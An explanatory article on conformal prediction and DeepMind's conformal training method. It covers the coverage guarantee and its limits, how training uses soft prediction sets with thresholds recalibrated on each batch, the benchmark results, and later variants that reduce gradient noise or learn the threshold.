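# Conformal training: DeepMind's "Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers"

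## What does a conformal classifier guarantee, and what was missing?

*Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (2021) is a machine-learning paper by David Stutz, Krishnamurthy (Dj) Dvijotham, Ali Taylan Cemgil and Arnaud Doucet of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented at the ICLR conference in 2022. Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure that replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees that the set contains the true one with a chosen probability. Practitioners normally apply it after training. Stutz and colleagues developed conformal training, which builds the procedure into training so that the classifier learns to produce sets that are small or have other properties a user wants.

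### Accuracy and softmax probabilities

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its developers usually report its accuracy, the share of held-out test examples on which its top answer is right. One network that Stutz and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has an accuracy of 82.6%. Because that figure is an average over many photographs, it doesn't show whether the network is wrong about a particular one. If the network is wrong, the user also has no list of other classes to consider. Both limitations matter in medical diagnosis, the paper's main motivating application.

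Besides its top answer, the network outputs a number for each class. Its last step, the softmax function, converts raw scores (logits) into positive numbers that sum to 1. These look like probabilities, but answers with a softmax value of 0.9 are not guaranteed to be right nine times in ten. In 2017 Chuan Guo and others showed that accurate modern networks are systematically overconfident. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) summarises this finding and the many later methods for correcting the problem. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current-generation models are typically underconfident on data like those they trained on, while older networks are overconfident on such data and become more so as the data shift. Because the error can go in either direction, a user cannot correct it by lowering every softmax value by a standard amount.

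The problem would be easy if the true class probabilities were known, and *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) starts from this ideal case. If three classes have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for some input, and the user wants 90% certainty, one lists classes from the most probable down until the total reaches 0.9, which takes two classes. With a network's estimates in place of the true probabilities, the 90% is no longer guaranteed, because the estimates may be poor. Conformal prediction keeps the estimates and corrects the cut-off.

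### Calibration and prediction

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used in training. The user also picks an error rate α, the maximum allowed probability that the prediction set misses the true class.

The calibration and prediction steps both leave the network unchanged. Calibration computes a conformity score for each calibration example, which measures how well the true class fits the input according to the model. It then sorts these scores and takes a threshold τ from them. Prediction computes a score for every possible class of a new input and keeps the classes that pass the threshold.

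Conformal methods differ in how they score each class. The simplest is threshold conformal prediction (THR), introduced in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016). The score is the class's predicted probability, and the prediction set contains every class whose probability is at least τ. With n calibration examples, τ is the k-th lowest true-class score, where k is α(n+1) rounded down.

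Adaptive prediction sets (APS), a method from Romano and colleagues, ranks the classes from most to least probable. A class's score is the total probability of the classes ranked above it plus a random share of its own. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a random share of one half, the scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95. A high score now means a poor fit, so the set contains the classes whose score is at most τ, and calibration sets τ to a high quantile of the true-class scores.

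Adding a class to a set increases the set's size by one and its chance of containing the true class by that class's probability. Admitting the most probable classes first, across all inputs, therefore reaches a given coverage with the fewest classes. Sadinle and colleagues proved that a single probability threshold, as in THR, gives the smallest sets on average if the probabilities are the true ones. Romano and colleagues object that the same threshold then applies to easy inputs, where one class has nearly all the probability, and to hard ones, where many classes share it. With τ at 0.2, an input whose ten classes all have probability 0.1 gets an empty set. In their simulations, THR-style sets fell well short of the target coverage on the slice of inputs where coverage was lowest, even when the method had the true probabilities. APS reached the target there, with slightly larger sets.

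Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true class. Inefficiency is the average number of classes in a set, so lower is better. In the slides for their ICLR talk, Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2022) show four images with sets of one, two, three and two classes. Only the three-class set leaves out the true class, so coverage is 75%, and inefficiency is 2.

### The guarantee and why it holds

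For a new input X with true class Y and prediction set C(X), the guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

If no two scores are equal, there is also a limit in the other direction:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

So the procedure does not exceed its target coverage by much. The random share in APS breaks ties, which makes the upper limit apply.

The proof needs only a fact about ranks, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets out in several forms. With n = 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1, α(n+1) = 2, so THR sets the threshold τ to the second-lowest of the 19 true-class scores. A new example's true class also has a score, although nobody knows which class that is. If all orders of the 20 examples are equally likely, the new example's score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 places from lowest to highest. It falls below τ only if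 it is the lowest or second-lowest, which has probability 2/20. The prediction set therefore contains the true class with probability 18/20, which is the 90% the user asked for.

This argument doesn't depend on how good the network is, so the 90% guarantee holds even for a poor one. It also holds when the calibration set is small.

Using n+1 in place of n keeps the probability of a miss within α. With 20 calibration examples and α = 0.1, α(n+1) is 2.1, which the conformal rule rounds down to 2. It therefore sets τ at the second-lowest score, and a new example falls below τ with probability 2/21, or about 9.5%. Allowing 10% of the calibration examples to miss would instead put τ at the third-lowest score and raise that probability to 3/21, or about 14%. The rule also requires a minimum number of calibration examples, which is nine at α = 0.1. With fewer, α(n+1) is below 1, no score is low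 enough to serve as the threshold, and every set must include every class. At α = 0.01 the minimum is 99.

### What it needs and what it leaves out

Exchangeability is the condition that every order of the examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy it. If a classifier is calibrated on one hospital's scans and then used on scans from a different machine, the two sets of scans may well not be exchangeable, and the rank argument then fails at its first step. Calibration examples must also stay out of the training data, because a network tends to score examples it was trained on too favourably.

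Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs and all possible calibration sets. The coverage from any particular calibration set is somewhat higher or lower. For independent data, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive that its standard deviation is about the square root of α(1−α)/(n+2). In the 19-example case that is 6.5 percentage points, which is a lot when the target is 90%. With the 5,000 calibration examples of the CIFAR10 experiments and α = 0.01, it is about 0.14 points, small enough to ignore in most uses.

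The coverage guarantee is an average over inputs, and a larger calibration set does not change that. Suppose 95% of examples belong to one of two classes. A procedure that always outputs only that class has 95% coverage but misses every member of the other class. Sadinle and colleagues give a less extreme example with two overlapping bell curves, where coverage can be close to 1 for the common class and very low for the rare one. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) describes systematic under-coverage of hard and rare classes whenever all classes share one threshold.

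Coverage for each class can be achieved by calibrating a separate threshold for every class. This takes roughly 1/α calibration examples per class, and a class with fewer is included in every prediction set. The requirement is hard to meet when there are thousands of classes and most are rare, as in plant identification. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) found in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* that existing methods forced a choice between small sets with poor coverage of individual classes and extremely large sets with good coverage.

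Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that exact coverage guarantees for each individual patient are impossible without assumptions about the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. It starts with any patient description x, with features that vary continuously, and any diagnosis y. It then alters the population very slightly, so that with a tiny probability it produces a patient with exactly description x, and such patients always have diagnosis y. A procedure that works for every population must include y at x with probability at least 1−α in the altered one. But a calibration set from the altered population is almost certain to look just like one from the original, so the procedure must include y at x there too, with practically the same probability. This holds for every y, so the procedure must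 include every diagnosis, for every patient, with probability at least 1−α, and a procedure that ignored the data could do as well. A doctor therefore can't take "99% coverage" as a guarantee for the particular patient in the room.

### The gap

A set that lists all ten classes satisfies the guarantee, because it always contains the true one, but it is useless. The value of a conformal classifier depends on how small its sets are, and the guarantee doesn't limit their size.

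The size of the prediction sets depends on the network. If its scores carried no information about the true class, every wrong class would pass the threshold as often as the right one, and the average set at α = 0.01 would contain about 9.9 of the ten CIFAR10 classes. The network used by Stutz and colleagues, which is 82.6% accurate, averages 2.93 classes under THR and 3.30 under APS. Much of that size is due to requiring 99% coverage. At α = 0.05, the same network averages 1.64 classes under THR and 2.06 under APS. Set sizes also vary a good deal around these averages because difficult classes get larger sets. For example, photographs of cats receive more candidate classes than photographs of automobiles.

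Before 2021, researchers who wanted smaller sets mostly changed the conformity score and left the network alone. The score does affect set size. For this network, applying THR to the logits instead of the probabilities raises the average set size from 2.93 to 3.92, while a regularised variant of APS reduces the APS average from 3.30 to 3.06. But the network itself was not trained to produce small sets.

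The network is usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that depends on the probability it gives to the true class of each training example, but not on the threshold τ. At α = 0.01 with 5,000 calibration examples, τ is roughly the 50th-lowest true-class score, so the hardest 1% of examples determine the threshold for all inputs. The size of a prediction set is then the number of classes whose scores reach τ. Cross-entropy training tends to help, since a more accurate network usually gives smaller sets. But it cannot trade a little accuracy for a better threshold, or shrink the sets for one class by letting those for another grow.

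Nicolo Colombo and Vladimir Vovk of Royal Holloway, University of London, had already tried to close this gap on a very small scale. Vovk is one of the inventors of conformal prediction. Their 2020 paper, *Training conformal predictors*, proposed training directly on a criterion that researchers used to judge finished conformal predictors. This criterion, which they call observed fuzziness, is the sum of the false labels' p-values, averaged over examples. A label's p-value is essentially the share of calibration scores that are no higher than the label's own score, and the label enters the prediction set when its p-value exceeds α. Low fuzziness therefore means that false labels are easy to exclude, whatever α the user later picks.

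The test was to tell one handwritten digit from the other nine in MNIST images. The model scored a label by the weighted share of training images that carried it, with nearer images counting for more. Its one adjustable parameter controlled how fast the weight fell with distance. Colombo and Vovk tried ten values and picked the best, either by fuzziness or by prediction error. They repeated this ten times for each digit and each dataset size (10, 20, 40 and 80 images). Choosing by fuzziness gave lower average fuzziness on test data in 39 of the 40 settings, and choosing by prediction error gave lower error in 35.

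Reducing fuzziness can conflict with reducing error, sometimes substantially. For the digit 8 with the largest datasets, training on fuzziness cut test fuzziness from 0.330 to 0.271 but raised the error from 7.8% to 21.5%. Because the datasets are small and the model is simple, this result is better evidence that the objective matters than of how much a deep network would gain.

The method also could not extend to a deep network. Trying ten values is practical for one parameter, but ten parameters would require ten billion combinations, and a deep network can have millions of parameters. Colombo and Vovk suggested replacing the search with gradient descent, the standard way of fitting networks. Stutz and colleagues, who do not cite the 2020 paper, took this approach. However, a class either passes a threshold or does not, and a small change in the network's weights usually does not affect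 which classes pass. The size of the set then stays the same, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

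## How does conformal training work?

Conformal training lets a class belong partially to a prediction set, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow. Each class has a membership between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly as the class's score passes the threshold τ. The memberships add up to a smooth version of the set's size, which training can reduce.

Training also needs a value for τ, which Stutz and colleagues get by running conformal prediction on each batch, the group of examples that the network processes between two weight updates. Most of their batches contain 100 or 500 examples.

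### One training step

For each batch, the training program does the following:

1. It splits the batch at random into a calibration half and a prediction half.
2. It computes the true-class score of each of the n examples in the calibration half and sets τ to the α(1 + 1/n) quantile of these scores.
3. For each example in the prediction half, it computes the score E of every class k and converts it into a membership, C_k = σ((E_k − τ)/T).
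4. It computes each example's size loss, max(0, Σ C_k − κ), averages these losses and takes the logarithm.
5. It computes the gradient of the result, including the effect of the weights on τ, and updates the weights.

In step 3, σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. A class at the threshold therefore has a membership of one half. The temperature T sets how abruptly membership changes around the threshold, and as T approaches zero, the soft set approaches the ordinary prediction set. The exact temperature matters little. On MNIST, temperatures from 0.1 to 5 all gave average set sizes between 2.18 and 2.20, while 0.01 gave 2.39 and 10 gave 2.29.

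The constant κ in step 4 is normally 1, so a set with a single class is not penalized. Noorani, Romero and colleagues (2024) say in *Conformal Risk Minimization with Variance Reduction* that the logarithm helps numerical stability. The logarithm also divides the gradient by the current loss, so only the proportional reduction in the loss matters.

Step 2 needs the gradient of a quantile. An ordinary sort returns one example's score as the threshold, so the gradient passes through that example alone. Stutz and colleagues instead used a differentiable sorting method, which can blend neighbouring scores. Later work suggests that they didn't need it, although the sigmoid in step 3 is essential. Noorani and colleagues prove that the ordinary quantile has a gradient except where two scores tie, which practically never happens with continuous scores. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal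 Risk Training*, generalise the method to other kinds of error, such as the share of tumour pixels that a model misses. They find the threshold by ordinary bisection and differentiate through the result.

Suppose that τ = 0.3 and T = 0.1, and that the network assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08 to three classes. Ordinary THR would include the first two. The memberships are listed below, along with the slope, which is how fast each membership changes with the class's probability.

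| Probability | (E − τ)/T | Membership | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 2.5 |
| 0.08 | −2.2 | 0.10 | 0.9 |

The memberships sum to 1.60, so the size loss with κ = 1 is 0.60. The borderline class has the steepest slope, so moving one percentage point of probability from it to the top class reduces the loss by about 0.02, compared with about 0.004 when the point comes from the third class. Training therefore concentrates on classes that a small change could remove from the set.

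### Where the labels come in

The size loss does not use the labels of the prediction half. In the example, it pushes the 0.32 class down even if that class is correct. Labels affect the size loss only through τ, which depends on the true-class scores in the calibration half.

Noorani and colleagues separate the two effects with the chain rule. For a size loss Ω and network weights θ,

dΩ/dθ = ∂Ω/∂θ + (∂Ω/∂τ) · (dτ/dθ).

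The first term is the effect of the weights on the scores in the prediction half with the threshold τ held fixed, and the second is their effect through τ. A higher τ makes every set smaller, so training pushes τ up. Noorani and colleagues show that dτ/dθ is the average gradient of the true-class score over examples whose score is exactly τ. To raise τ, the network must give those examples' true classes more probability. If the score of the calibration example at the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the size loss in the worked example falls from 0.60 to 0.56, and the sets of the other examples in the prediction half shrink too.

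At α = 0.01, the examples near τ are hard ones. A batch of 500 has 250 calibration examples, and τ lies near the second- or third-lowest of their true-class scores. Cross-entropy training pushes every example in the batch towards its correct class, while the size loss pushes only the few near τ that way. Examples that score even lower get almost no push, because they fall within the permitted 1% of misses.

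The moving threshold also prevents the network from shrinking its prediction sets by lowering all scores equally, because τ would fall by the same amount and the memberships would not change. In their ICLR slides, Stutz and colleagues give a related reason for leaving the true label out of the loss: coverage on the prediction half is already close to 1 − α.

### Why the authors trained on log-probabilities

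The worked example uses plain probabilities for simplicity. In the experiments, Stutz and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability as the training score, even for networks later tested with APS. Training on plain probabilities or APS scores was unstable. Ten MNIST networks trained with APS scores had an average set size of 5.79 under THR, with a standard deviation of 3.1 across networks. With log-probabilities, the average was 2.18 and the standard deviation was 0.025.

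The authors suspect that too little gradient reaches the network when the scores are probabilities. The softmax function makes this plausible. If the true class has probability p, a change in its logit changes p at a rate of p(1 − p) and log p at a rate of 1 − p. For a hard example with p = 0.01, the kind the threshold depends on, the rates are 0.0099 and 0.99.

Taking logarithms keeps the scores in the same order, so thresholding log-probabilities selects the same sets as THR and changes only the soft memberships. At T = 1, which the authors used on CIFAR10 when training with the size loss alone, membership simplifies to p/(p + τ), where τ is again a probability. The three classes in the example would then have memberships of 0.67, 0.52 and 0.21.

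### Why the guarantee survives

Coverage during training is only approximately 1 − α, since T is not zero and the calibration half is small. This does no harm, because Stutz and colleagues discard the training thresholds τ and calibrate the finished network in the ordinary way, with exact sorting and hard thresholds, on examples held out of training.

The coverage guarantee then holds as usual, because the rank argument behind it works for any trained network. A poor approximation during training can make the sets larger than necessary, but it cannot reduce coverage below the target. Conformally trained MNIST networks had an average coverage of 99.03% against a target of 99%. The user can also choose any conformal method after training.

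### Training with a fixed threshold

A simpler approach is to fix τ in advance. *Optimized conformal classification using gradient descent approximation* (Bellotti, 2021) trains a smooth approximation of a conformal predictor by gradient descent, then uses the resulting parameters in an ordinary conformal predictor. During training, the prediction set includes every class whose logit exceeds 1. This cut-off is arbitrary, since logits are unbounded and the network can adapt to any value. Stutz and colleagues describe Bellotti's method as concurrent work, and also tried their own more general version, called coverage training.

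With τ fixed, the network can minimize the size loss alone by pushing every score below τ, which makes every set empty. If the loss only rewards including the true class, the network can minimize it by including every class in every set. Both methods therefore balance the size loss against a second loss. Bellotti uses the squared difference between the batch's soft coverage and 1 − α, while coverage training penalizes each example whose true class has a membership below 1.

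The user must tune the weight between the two losses. Coverage training also requires a guess at τ, although a suitable value depends on the dataset and changes as the network improves. On MNIST, coverage training with log-probabilities gave larger sets than cross-entropy training (2.50 classes versus 2.23), and Stutz and colleagues suspect the fixed threshold was the cause. Recalibrating on a large held-out set after every update would avoid the problem, but it would use up training examples and computing time. Splitting each batch solves the same problem with fewer examples and less computing time.

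Another option is to make coverage an explicit constraint. In *Efficient and Differentiable Conformal Prediction with General Function Classes*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2022) minimise set size subject to a limit on the share of misses. They point out that ordinary conformal calibration already solves such a problem, with τ as the only adjustable parameter. To handle more parameters, they add the constraint to the objective as a weighted penalty (a Lagrangian) and recalibrate on separate data to get exact coverage. Conformal training doesn't need this penalty because it resets τ on every batch so that about 1 − α of the calibration half passes.

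### Giving chosen classes smaller sets

The size loss treats all classes alike. Stutz and colleagues found that training with it alone reduces the overall set size but hardly changes how set size varies across classes, so difficult classes still get larger sets. To change this, they multiply each example's size loss by a weight that depends on the example's true class.

With a weight of 10, set sizes fell by 20% or more for many CIFAR10 classes, including cats, though the average across all classes usually rose slightly. On CIFAR100, a benchmark of photographs in 100 classes, the authors weighted groups of five related classes and reduced a group's set size by more than 30%. The technique worked for both easy and difficult classes. It was less flexible with only two classes. On a dataset of white wines, they could shrink the sets for bad wines, which are the minority, but not the sets for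 good wines.

"Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers" suggests that a hospital could accept larger sets for high-risk conditions in return for smaller ones for low-risk conditions, which would shift doctors' time towards the high-risk cases. However, the size loss reduces the membership of the true class along with the others, so the sets for cats may become smaller partly because they leave out "cat" more often. Marginal coverage allows this as long as other classes make up for it. Calibrating a separate threshold for each class would prevent it, and this is compatible with conformal training. CIFAR10 has about 500 calibration examples per class, which is enough at α = 0.01.

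The user also has to choose the weights. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) replaces them with class-specific constraints that the algorithm adjusts during training, and reports better results than conformal training even when some classes are very rare.

### Keeping chosen classes out of a set

The second tool is the classification loss, which controls which classes a set contains. For an example with true class y, it is

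L_{y,y} · (1 − C_y) + Σ_{k≠y} L_{y,k} · C_k.

The user fills in the loss matrix L, which has a row for each true class and a column for each class that might enter the set. Training then minimises the logarithm of the average of the loss from L plus the size loss weighted by λ. If L has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the loss from L only penalises leaving out the true class, and the labels of the prediction half enter the loss directly. Stutz and colleagues found that this version generally gave slightly smaller sets than the size loss alone.

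A positive off-diagonal entry penalises a particular wrong class. Suppose the true class in the worked example has probability 0.32. The diagonal term is then 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, and an entry of 1 for the top class adds 0.95. A larger diagonal entry increases the penalty for leaving out the corresponding class. In the wine dataset, this raised the measured coverage of bad wines, but coverage for that class was not guaranteed.

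"Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers" first applies the matrix to pairs of classes that often appear together in prediction sets. In Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, penalising the confusion of coats with shirts reduced it by roughly 1%, but coats and pullovers then appeared together more often. Accuracy had hardly changed and coverage was fixed, so the uncertainty had moved to another pair. On CIFAR10, small penalties reduced confusion quickly, and larger ones reduced it only a little further.

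Stutz and colleagues also tried to separate whole groups of classes. In medicine, the aim is to keep very high-risk conditions out of the sets of low-risk patients, who might otherwise face needless anxiety and tests. For CIFAR100, they divided the classes into 35 "human-made" and 65 "natural" ones and counted how often the set for an example from one group included any class from the other.

| Penalty | Average set size | Human-made examples with a natural class in the set | Natural examples with a human-made class in the set |
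|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.44 | 40.09% | 29.6% |
| On natural classes in human-made examples' sets | 16.50 | 15.77% | 70.26% |
| On human-made classes in natural examples' sets | 11.35 | 45.37% | 17.56% |

The first penalty reduced the overlap it targeted from 40.09% to 15.77%. However, the average set size grew by 58%, which the authors call a slight increase in their main text, and the overlap in the other direction more than doubled. The second penalty reduced its target from 29.6% to 17.56%, while the average set size grew by only 9%.

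The first penalty may have had such a large downside because the network lowered the scores of natural classes in general. Natural examples would then have lower true-class scores, calibration would have to reduce the threshold τ to maintain coverage, and more human-made classes would pass the threshold. If the same happened in a clinic, the network would give high-risk conditions lower scores, and the prediction sets for patients with those conditions might omit the right diagnosis more often, which the marginal guarantee would not prevent.

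Penalties aimed at a single class on CIFAR10 increased average set size less, from 2.84 to 2.89 and 2.92 in two separate runs. One run reduced the share of cat photographs whose sets included another class from 98.92% to 91.60%. The other, with the opposite penalty, reduced the share of other photographs whose sets included "cat" from 36.52% to 26.43%.

Training the classifier to separate CIFAR10's vehicles from its animals mostly failed. The share of vehicle photographs whose sets included an animal fell only from 22.22% to 20.00%, while the share of animal photographs whose sets included a vehicle rose from 16.45% to 22.69%. Penalising this second overlap directly did not reduce it below its original level, but left it at 16.73%. Stutz and colleagues suggest that ten classes leave less room for trade-offs than a hundred, and that vehicles and animals overlapped little to begin with.

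## Does conformal training produce smaller prediction sets?

In the 2022 paper, conformal training with the classification loss produced smaller prediction sets on average than cross-entropy training on all five main benchmarks. Most of the reductions under THR were only a few per cent. Later researchers found the method unreliable on harder tasks, and several have published modified versions that do better.

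### The original results

Stutz and colleagues set α to 0.01 for both training and testing. For each method and dataset, they trained ten networks on resampled versions of the training set. They tested each network on ten random splits of the held-out examples into calibration and test sets, so most results are averages over 100 trials. The networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST (handwritten letters in 52 classes) were small. For CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, they first trained a deep network, a ResNet, with cross-entropy and then retrained only its last layer with conformal training.

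The table lists average set sizes. "Full" means conformal training with both the size loss and the classification loss.

| Dataset | THR, cross-entropy | THR, Bellotti | THR, size loss only | THR, full | APS, cross-entropy | APS, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.23 | 2.70 | 2.18 | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.05 | 1.90 | 1.69 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 1.72 |
| EMNIST | 2.66 | 3.48 | 2.66 | 2.49 | 4.23 | 2.87 |
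| CIFAR10 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR100 | 10.63 | 10.91 | 10.78 | 10.44 | 16.62 | 12.73 |

Under THR, only the full version of conformal training gives the consistent reduction in set size that the paper describes. With the size loss alone, conformal training ties with cross-entropy on EMNIST and is slightly worse on CIFAR100. The full version reduces set size by 18.5% on Fashion-MNIST and by between 1.8% and 6.4% on the other datasets. Small gains can still be real, since the standard deviation across training runs on MNIST was below 0.03 classes. But each dataset's settings were chosen by measuring set size on splits of the same held-out examples, so a difference of 1% or 2% could partly reflect tuning.

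On CIFAR10, coverage training, the simpler variant with a fixed threshold, also reached 2.84 classes, so recalibrating on every batch had no visible benefit there. Stutz and colleagues attribute the small CIFAR gains to the features, which were frozen after cross-entropy training. Training a larger network on top of those features did not help (2.89 classes versus 2.88), so the simplicity of the last layer probably did not limit the gains.

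The gains are larger with APS, ranging from 11% to 32%. But the improved APS sets are still larger than those of an ordinary network with THR on EMNIST (2.87 versus 2.66) and CIFAR100 (12.73 versus 10.63). Someone who only wants small sets on these datasets would do better to switch to THR than to retrain for APS. The APS gains matter mainly to users who want APS's more even coverage of easy and hard inputs.

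Conformal training also added little to an ensemble of 18 CIFAR10 networks. The individual networks' prediction sets averaged 3.10 classes. Training a small network on their combined outputs reduced this to 2.40 with cross-entropy and 2.35 with conformal training.

### The cost in accuracy

On EMNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.1% with the size loss alone and to 77.5% with the full version. On MNIST, it fell from 92.4% to 90.2% and 91.2%, respectively. Stutz and colleagues report that accuracy typically drops by two to six percentage points for networks trained from scratch, but on the wine dataset it dropped by nine points, from 82.8% to 73.8%, while the average set size barely changed. The CIFAR networks, which used frozen features, lost less than 1.5 points.

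Accuracy can fall while sets shrink because the size loss doesn't reward ranking the true class first. On EMNIST, a set containing "O" and "o" has two classes whichever the network ranks first. The lower accuracy does no harm if a person will consider the whole set, but it is a drawback if the network must also give a single answer.

### Why training sometimes fails

On MNIST, training with the size loss worked with batches of 500 or 1,000 examples but failed with batches of 100. With the smaller batches, average set size rose to between 7.3 and 9.7 of the ten classes across the three learning rates tested, and accuracy fell to between 11% and 22%, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

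Stutz and colleagues suggest that such batches have too few calibration examples. A batch of 100 has 50 calibration examples, so at α = 0.01, α(n+1) is 0.51. Because this is below 1, no observed score is a valid threshold. A valid threshold requires at least 99 calibration examples, which means a batch of at least 198.

This can't be the whole explanation, because batches of 100 were the best choice on Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST and CIFAR100, and Fashion-MNIST had the largest gain under THR. MNIST training also failed when the authors raised the training α to 0.1 and kept their other settings, which reduced accuracy to 12.9%. With 250 calibration examples, a valid threshold was easy to find at that α. The authors say the other settings need retuning when α is much higher.

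Noorani and colleagues identified a different problem, which affects batches of every size. Each weight update depends partly on the gradient of τ, which should be an average over all possible examples at the threshold. A larger batch gives a more accurate value for τ, but its gradient still comes from a single example.

In ordinary training, using 100 times as many examples divides the variance of the gradient by 100. But Noorani and colleagues prove that the variance in conformal training levels off above zero, because noise in the gradient of the threshold τ passes into the gradient of the whole loss. The differentiable sorting in the original method doesn't necessarily help, because with weak enough smoothing it returns exactly the same threshold as an ordinary sort.

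Their fix, variance-reduced conformal training, keeps the batch's value of τ but replaces its gradient with the average gradient of the m calibration examples whose scores are closest to τ. A larger m reduces the noise but biases the estimate, because it includes examples further from the threshold. If m includes every calibration example and the scores are log-probabilities, the average points in the same direction as cross-entropy training.

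The repaired method had the smallest average sets on all five datasets tested. Comparing it with conformal training is the fairest test of the repair, since both used the same settings. On CIFAR10 at α = 0.1, sets averaged 2.88 classes with cross-entropy, 2.81 with conformal training and 2.51 with the repaired version. The repair also reduced conformal training's standard deviation from 0.39 to 0.04.

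On OrganAMNIST, a dataset of abdominal CT scans, the average set sizes were 4.82 for cross-entropy, 6.36 for conformal training and 4.78 for the repaired version. The repair eliminated the increase in set size, but its advantage of 0.04 over cross-entropy is tiny compared with the standard deviations of 0.75 and 1.18. The repaired version's results also varied more than those of conformal training on this dataset, so reducing noise in the gradient did not always make results more stable.

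These figures cannot be combined with the original ones. Both teams trained a linear MNIST model with cross-entropy and tested it at α = 0.01, but Noorani and colleagues report an average set size of 4.12 classes, while Stutz and colleagues report 2.23.

### Is set size enough to learn from?

One possible reason for the failures is noise. Another is that set size gives the network too little information about which class is right. Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024) argue this in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*. They relate set size to conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the class that remains once the input is known. If s classes are equally likely, this uncertainty is log s.

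A prediction set puts an upper limit on conditional entropy. With probability of about 1 − α, the true class is one of the |C| classes in the set, which leaves an uncertainty of at most log |C|. Otherwise, it is one of the K − |C| remaining classes, which leaves at most log(K − |C|). The limit is the weighted average of these two amounts plus the uncertainty about which case applies. Correia and colleagues then loosen it by replacing K − |C| with K and the average of log |C| with the logarithm of the average size:

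H(Y|X) ≤ constant + (1 − α + 1/(n+1)) · log E|C(X)|.

Minimising the right-hand side is the same as minimising the logarithm of average set size, which is essentially what the size loss does. The size loss therefore corresponds to an upper bound on conditional entropy. This bound is loose, partly because it treats every class in the set as equally likely. A tighter version uses the network's probabilities within the set, so it decreases when the network gives the true class a larger share. Cross-entropy is also an upper bound on conditional entropy.

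This is a reason to try the tighter bounds, but it doesn't prove that they give smaller sets. Conditional entropy is a fixed property of the data, and a network can lower a bound on it without shrinking its sets. Correia and colleagues hope that tighter bounds will push the network towards the true class probabilities, which would give the smallest sets.

"Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers" tested this by training whole networks from scratch. On CIFAR100 with THR and α = 0.01, prediction sets averaged 19.70 classes with cross-entropy training and 32.80 with conformal training. Adding the classification loss raised the average to 66.48. The bound based on the network's own probabilities gave 14.61. Differences were small on the easier datasets. On EMNIST, for example, sets averaged 1.99 classes with conformal training and 2.06 with cross-entropy, with standard deviations of about 0.1.

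Conformal training of every layer did much worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR100. This is evidence against the idea that frozen features were the only thing limiting the method. The result doesn't contradict the 2022 paper, in which conformal training only fine-tuned a pretrained network.

It also shows that networks with similar accuracy can produce sets of very different sizes at 99% coverage. The cross-entropy network of Correia and colleagues was 72.2% accurate and averaged 19.70 classes per set, while that of Stutz and colleagues was 73.4% accurate and averaged 10.63.

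The method was just as erratic in federated learning, where many devices train a shared network without pooling their data. Correia and colleagues used each device's identity as extra information to form the sets. On CIFAR100, the sets averaged 41.2 classes with conformal training and 52.3 with cross-entropy, both under THR. On CIFAR10, conformal training's sets contained all ten classes, while cross-entropy's averaged 2.30. The researchers had reused the settings from centralised training and suspect that conformal training is especially sensitive to them.

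### Newer methods

In *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training*, Shi, Shahrokhi and colleagues (2025) treat the threshold τ as a parameter learned alongside the network, instead of estimating it afresh on each batch. At α = 0.1, each true class that falls outside its set loosens the threshold by 0.9 of a step, and each one inside tightens it by 0.1 of a step. These updates balance when the sets miss the true class for one example in ten. The network minimises cross-entropy plus a size loss, with the current threshold held fixed. This method removes the noisy gradient of τ and relies on cross-entropy to raise the true-class scores.

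The paper proves that the error in a batch-based size loss shrinks no faster than 1/s for batches of s examples, while the new method's error shrinks at least as fast as about 1/√n for n training examples. The comparison assumes that s is no larger than √n. For the CIFAR training sets of Stutz and colleagues, √n is about 212, so their CIFAR10 batches of 500 don't meet this assumption. The comparison also assumes that the learned threshold reaches its correct value. The paper doesn't prove that it will, but in one CIFAR100 experiment the threshold's error was close to zero after 35 passes through the data.

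Shi and colleagues tested two network architectures on three image datasets at α = 0.1. Their method's sets were on average 20% smaller than those of the best competing method. Conformal training did worse than cross-entropy in four of the twelve comparisons, although it reduced set size by 15% and 23% under THR on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs.

Another competitor was a 2022 method by Bat-Sheva Einbinder, Yaniv Romano, Matteo Sesia and Yanfei Zhou, designed to reduce overconfidence. It penalises a network when the APS scores of the true classes are not spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be if the network's probabilities were correct. The method gave smaller sets than conformal training in ten of the twelve comparisons, although reducing set size was not its main purpose.

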